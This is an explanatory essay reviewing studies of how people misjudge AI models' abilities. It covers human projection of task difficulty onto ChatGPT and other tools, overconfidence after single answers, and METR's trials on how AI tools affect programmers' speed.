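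Vafa and colleagues tested whether this happens with real models by giving questions to eight of them and using BERT to estimate what people would expect after seeing one answer. Their score rewards confidence in answers that turn out right and doubt about answers that turn out wrong. The doubt counts more the surer a user wants to be before relying on a model. Right and wrong answers count equally for a user who wants to be 50% sure, but a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one for a user who wants to be 99% sure. The table shows four of the eight models.

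| How sure the user wants to be | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models when mistakes counted little and the worst when they counted most. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence. In one example, Llama-2 (70B) correctly answered an economics question about income and spending. People who saw this became more confident that the model could work out a short arithmetic expression, which it got wrong.

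The result for serious mistakes is weaker than it sounds. GPT-4 was still the best model for a user who wanted to be 90% sure. At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the model on questions it got wrong. By BERT's estimate, people gave GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance of being right on those questions, and gave Alpaca, a much weaker model, roughly 61%. That difference is tiny and comes from a sample of 500 pairs.

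The score also doesn't account for how often a model is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-4 gets 20 questions in 100 wrong and people rely on 62% of those wrong answers, while Alpaca gets 60 wrong and people rely on 61% of them. GPT-4 would mislead people about 12 times and Alpaca about 37 times. So the comparison is decent evidence that people could not tell which questions GPT-4 would fail, but it doesn't show that they would have been safer with a weaker model.

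In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) analyse a mathematical model of a worker who divides limited effort among projects done jointly with an AI system. If the worker overestimates the system, a more capable one can lead the worker to put in so much less effort that total output falls. Qi and Wang assume this overestimate, so whether people make it still has to be measured.

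### The formula behind human projection

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, offer an explanation of how people generalise from an answer. They think people use the same reasoning that works for students, and they gave human projection its name. Examiners often describe a student by an ability *a* and a task by a difficulty *d*, with a chance of success of

1/(1 + exp(*d* − *a*)).

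The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and it rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux's argument depends only on some general features of this formula, but numbers make it easier to follow.

Suppose a student's ability is equally likely to be +1 or −1. An easy task has a difficulty of −2 and a hard one a difficulty of +2.

| What the student does | Chance if ability is high | Chance if ability is low | Probability of low ability afterwards |
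|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the easy task | 5% | 27% | 85% |
| Fails the hard task | 73% | 95% | 57% |
| Solves the easy task | 95% | 73% | 43% |
| Solves the hard task | 27% | 5% | 15% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. For the first row, it is 0.269/(0.269 + 0.047), or 85%. Failing the easy task is strong evidence that a student is weak, because strong students rarely fail it. Failing the hard task is only weak evidence, since most students fail it whatever their ability. Likewise, success on the hard task is much stronger evidence of ability than success on the easy one.

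Suppose the two tasks are equally hard for a language model, with a difficulty of 0. Failing either one would then make low ability 73% likely. Someone who projects human difficulty onto the model will put the likelihood at 85% after it fails the task that is easy for people, which is too high, and at 57% after it fails the other, which is too low. If the task that is easy for people is the hard one for the model, the correct figure after failing it is only 57%.

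The error grows when they predict the next answer. After seeing the model fail the task that people find easy, they give it about an 8% chance of succeeding at the task that people find hard. If both tasks have a difficulty of 0 for the model, the correct figure is 39%.

People may also project only partly. Dreyfuss and Raux define perceived difficulty as λ times the task's difficulty for humans plus (1 − λ) times its difficulty for the model, where λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (full projection). In the example, someone with λ = 0.5 would perceive the easy task's difficulty as −1 and would think low ability 81% likely after a failure.

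Dreyfuss and Raux don't call it a bias to predict a model's performance from how well people would do. For someone who knows nothing about how the model works, that is a reasonable first guess, and it leads to good predictions whenever the model has trouble with roughly the same tasks as people.

### ChatGPT and school mathematics

To test the idea, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for people differed from their difficulty for AI. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international mathematics test for schools and measured the human difficulty of each as the share of adults who got it wrong. In August 2023, they gave the same problems to ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5. Many of the problems had never been online, which lowers the risk that the model had seen them in training. ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, and its success rate was about the same on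 problems people found easy as on those they found hard.

In the experiment, 911 people solved some of these problems and estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving each one, while another 222 estimated a random person's chance. Each group earned money for accurate estimates, and neither knew about the other. People gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. Their average estimate of 80% was very close to ChatGPT's actual success rate, but they misjudged which problems it would fail.

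The estimates for a random person fell about twice as steeply with difficulty as those for ChatGPT. People may have projected only partly onto ChatGPT, or they may have taken it for a strong student. Dreyfuss and Raux compared the estimates for ChatGPT with those of the most optimistic tenth of the people judging a person, and the slopes were almost the same. This supports the second explanation, at least partly.

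Next, participants saw ChatGPT's result on one more problem and revised an earlier estimate. As human projection predicts, their confidence fell further after a failure on an easy problem than after one on a hard problem, and rose further after a success on a hard problem than after one on an easy problem. The regression estimates imply that the problem's difficulty made a difference of about 13 percentage points after a success but only about 5 after a failure.

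One possible reason is that the estimates they revised were all for hard problems. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people may also reason directly from one task to a similar one, which would make a result on another hard problem seem more relevant.

Dreyfuss and Raux acknowledge that the flat pattern of ChatGPT's results comes from one old model and one set of problems. The pattern suited the experiment because any link between people's estimates and human difficulty had to come from the people rather than from ChatGPT's results.

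Besides their sense of what is difficult, people project their own choices onto AI. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes a laboratory experiment in which people predicted the choices of generative AI and of other people. They projected their own choices about equally strongly onto both, but their predictions about other people were substantially more accurate.

### Choosing whether to use an AI

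Wrong beliefs about a model might not matter much if people corrected them with experience. Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether they do. Participants assigned 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI, and learned after each choice whether the answer was right. Half were grade-school problems, which people got right 78% of the time, and half were high-school problems, which people got right 23% of the time. The AI was right 66% of the time on both. The best policy was therefore to assign the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI.

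Someone who projects fully can't settle on that policy. Once they see the AI beat people at hard problems, they conclude that it has more ability and must also be better at easy ones. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that in their model such a person ends up using the AI for everything or for nothing.

They also expected people to project more when an AI seems human. One group worked with an AI called "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and whose sample answers appeared as if someone were typing them. The other group worked with a "black box", described without any reference to a person. At the end, participants chose who would solve ten more problems of each type.

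| Final choice | "Morgan" (59 people) | "Black box" (58 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI for both types | 34% | 15% |
| AI for hard problems only (the best choice) | 55% | 73% |

The difference in the first row fits the prediction, but most people in both groups found the best policy, so 60 rounds of feedback may have taught them a lot. The mistake also had a fairly small effect on the score. Someone who used the AI for everything could expect 13.2 right answers out of 20, compared with 14.4 under the best policy and 10.1 with people alone.

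These figures come from the second of two samples. In the first, larger sample, the black box also made people less likely to use the AI for everything, but it didn't make them more likely to choose well. Dreyfuss and Raux concluded that many participants had misjudged how hard the problems were for people, so they labelled the problems by school level in the second sample. This change was sensible, but it makes the second row less convincing than the first.

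Their last experiment used a real chatbot, Dewey, which answers questions on a parenting website. Dewey looks for the closest match to a question among answers that people have already checked. When it fails, it usually gives good advice about something else. Asked which car seat to buy, for example, it might explain where in the car to install one or discuss brands of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person who misunderstood the question would be more likely to give the first.

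Dreyfuss and Raux found five pairs of real failures that parents had rated as equally useless but not equally reasonable. They then showed 905 parents and expectant parents three useful answers followed by two failures. Half saw the more reasonable failures and half saw the less reasonable ones. Among those who saw the less reasonable failures, estimates of how often the chatbot, Dewey, was right fell 80% further, and trust fell 75% further. When offered a link to either Dewey or a list of articles, 39% of this group chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the other group.

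Only 1.3% and 3.3% went on to use it within three weeks, or about 6 and 15 people. The choice of link is better evidence because it involves far more people. The participants' reaction was understandable, since someone who doesn't know that Dewey only matches questions to stored answers can't know that a bizarre failure is no stronger evidence of poor quality than a sensible one.

### An experiment where easy errors were no worse

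Another test of how errors affect people's willingness to use a tool gave a different result. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (April 2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. Each person saw its results on ten tasks, from a row of three boxes to larger diagrams with branches. The researchers had the tool make one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones.

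Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and earn 50 cents for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and wrote an instruction for the tool. Under this rule, nobody gains by bidding more or less than the chance is worth to them.

The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Partly because of Dreyfuss and Raux's work, Anthis and colleagues had predicted that errors on easy diagrams would lower bids more than errors on hard ones. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.16).

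People who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI were an exception. When they saw five errors, they bid significantly less if the errors were on easy diagrams. Anthis and colleagues found this while exploring the data, so it needs a new test. People who know less about AI may rely more on what they know about people, which would explain the result.

### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement may come from the formula itself. Anthis and colleagues' participants saw results on all ten tasks, so those who saw the tool fail at easy diagrams also saw it succeed at hard ones. With the numbers used earlier, a student's failure on the easy task and success on the hard one cancel out exactly, leaving the student equally likely to have high or low ability, because 0.047 × 0.269 equals 0.269 × 0.047. The same is true of a student who solves the easy task and fails the hard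 one, since 0.953 × 0.731 equals 0.731 × 0.953.

For any number of tasks, once someone has seen the results on a fixed set, only the number of errors matters under the formula. People who projected human difficulty completely would therefore have bid the same in both conditions, as these people roughly did. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants saw one extra result, or saw different failures after identical successes, so the effect of difficulty did not cancel out. It cancels exactly only under this formula, but something similar may happen when people judge a whole list of results.

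Opposite reactions could also have cancelled out in the averages. Someone who noticed that the tool failed at simple diagrams but managed complex ones should have bid less for the simple ones and more for the complex ones. The new tasks included both kinds, so the average bid might hardly have moved even if people had learned the pattern perfectly.

Chance is a third possibility. Anthis and colleagues designed the study to detect differences of about 5 cents, but two extra errors lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents. Errors on easy tasks could therefore have had an effect of that size without it showing up clearly.

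People's beliefs about AI may also differ from what they will pay for it. Participants rated how useful they expected AI to be before and after the experiment, and these ratings did depend on which tasks the tool had failed. The reported p-value of 0.036 came from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.07, which is weak support.

Anthis and colleagues prefer the explanation that people may not have minded the strange errors because they could easily predict them. People readily rely on a calculator, which is nothing like a person, because they know what it can do. In the experiment, the errors always fell at one end of the range of difficulty, the tasks appeared in order of difficulty, and a summary followed. The researchers propose testing their explanation with errors that are harder to predict, such as ones triggered by unusual characters in the labels. Few users of a real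 chatbot see ten results in order of difficulty, so the experiment may not apply as well to them.

### Expecting an AI's abilities to go together

The formula gives each person or model a single ability, but people know that someone can be good at history and bad at mathematics. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues tested whether people also expect an AI's ability to vary by subject in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023). In January 2023 they had 203 online workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and the score of a partner, which was either another person or an "AI system".

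The researchers chose AI systems and people with similar scores in each subject, so any difference between workers' estimates for AI and human partners came from what the workers believed about AI. Some workers learned the true scores after every set. Those who got no feedback thought an AI partner had scored 3 points more than they had themselves, and a human partner 0.8 points more.

The workers who got feedback noticed that their partner was better at some subjects than others. A version of the formula with a separate ability for each subject fitted their estimates better than one with a single ability. But the workers expected an AI's abilities to be much more closely related than a person's. The first round of feedback on a weak AI covered all four subjects. Afterward, they lowered their estimates by similar amounts in every subject, including mathematics and video games, where they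 had already been too pessimistic.

Participants adjusted quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. By the end, they still rated a strong AI about 0.6 points higher than an equally strong person. They also thought a weak partner was about as good as they were, although it had scored about 3 points lower. They made this second error with both people and AIs, so it can't be due to ideas about AI.

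This result may be correct even if Vafa and colleagues are also right that most answers don't change what people expect elsewhere, though the two findings seem to conflict. Kelly and colleagues' workers repeatedly saw scores on whole sets of questions, while Vafa and colleagues' participants saw one answer to one question. A score of 4 out of 12 may well suggest a weak system, whereas a single wrong answer about a video game is poor evidence about anything.

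Inferring one ability from another is riskier with language models than with people because the models' errors are uneven. A chemist who finds a model excellent at chemistry may trust it too much on patent law. Someone who sees a model add badly may assume it is bad at everything, when perhaps it fails only because it has to write the first digit before it has worked out the carries.

### Whether experts make the same mistakes

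Most participants in these experiments were online workers, members of the public or parents rather than experts. They usually earned a few dollars for a short session. None of the experiments compared experts with other people, so we have to guess how far the results apply to experts.

Experts may do better because they can spot a wrong answer that sounds right, and some know how language models fail. The exploratory result about people who rarely follow AI news also suggests that familiarity with AI reduces human projection. But expertise in a subject doesn't necessarily include familiarity with AI. A mathematician knows much better than most people how hard a problem is for mathematicians, and so might project that difficulty onto a model with more confidence. Arkoudas did something like this in print when he argued that a person who made GPT-4's mistakes would clearly lack basic concepts.

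Dreyfuss and Raux cite two studies in which professionals misjudged how much to rely on an AI in their own field, which suggests that expertise isn't enough to prevent this mistake. In one, highly trained consultants did worse with GPT-4 than without it when they misjudged whether a task was within its abilities. In the other, radiologists who saw good AI predictions became no more accurate, because they gave the predictions the wrong weight. Neither study isolates the effect of human projection.

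### Programmers who thought AI had sped them up

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that experienced programmers misjudged how AI tools affected their speed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran the trial between February and June 2025. It covered 246 tasks by 16 programmers, on software projects they had known for an average of five years. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI tools to cut the time a task took by 24%. Afterwards, they believed the tools had cut it by 20%, but tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

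According to Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*, the programmers in the trial chose real tasks from their own lists, split them into pieces of an hour or two, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The programmers recorded their screens and reported how long they spent. Because they made their estimates before they knew which tasks would allow AI, the researchers could use the estimates to adjust for differences in task length.

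The 95% interval is wide, from 2% to 39% longer, but even its lower end is far from the 20% saving the programmers believed in. Nobody knows why the programmers were so wrong. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the trial does "not fully speak to" this question, and that it measured only time, which is one aspect of productivity.

People other than programmers may make this mistake too. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports an experiment in which people expected AI help to shorten a task by 68.5 seconds on average. Their predictions did not match actual completion times in any of the four task categories or at either level of difficulty.

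METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down is now out of date. In a February update, METR (2026) described a second experiment, begun in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who had also been in the first trial were 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and the new recruits were 4% faster (interval from 15% faster to 9% slower).

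Both estimates are probably too low, because programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would otherwise take 20. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much.

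The programmers' forecasts did contain some information. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the new data, estimated a speedup of 12% on tasks where the programmers had predicted a substantial saving, compared with 6% overall. So they may have been better at predicting which tasks AI would help with than how much time it would save.

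In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers, mostly programmers, academics and other researchers. At the median, respondents reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as building an interactive chart. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

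METR's own staff reported the smallest gains. They knew about the earlier trial, and METR leans weakly towards thinking this made their estimates more realistic, though it may instead have made them too cautious. The survey probably isn't representative, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

Anthropic's employees gave even higher estimates. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they estimated in informal polls in October that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR, which spent more than two months examining the company's data, treated the polls as very weak evidence. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The employees were estimating their own speedup, while METR was estimating the company's, which is smaller, so the polls may be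 less exaggerated than the gap suggests.

METR's trial gives us reason to doubt an expert who watches a model solve a problem and then estimates how much time it will save. That estimate requires imagining how long the work would have taken without the model, and the programmers in the trial got it badly wrong even after using the tools for many hours on their own work. The trial didn't test whether they could tell right answers from wrong ones, so it gives us little reason to doubt a mathematician who checks a proof and calls it correct.

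An expert who wants a better estimate can repeat the trial on a small scale by listing some tasks, guessing how long each will take, tossing a coin to decide which to do with the model, and timing them all. A dozen tasks would be enough to detect a large effect but not a small one.
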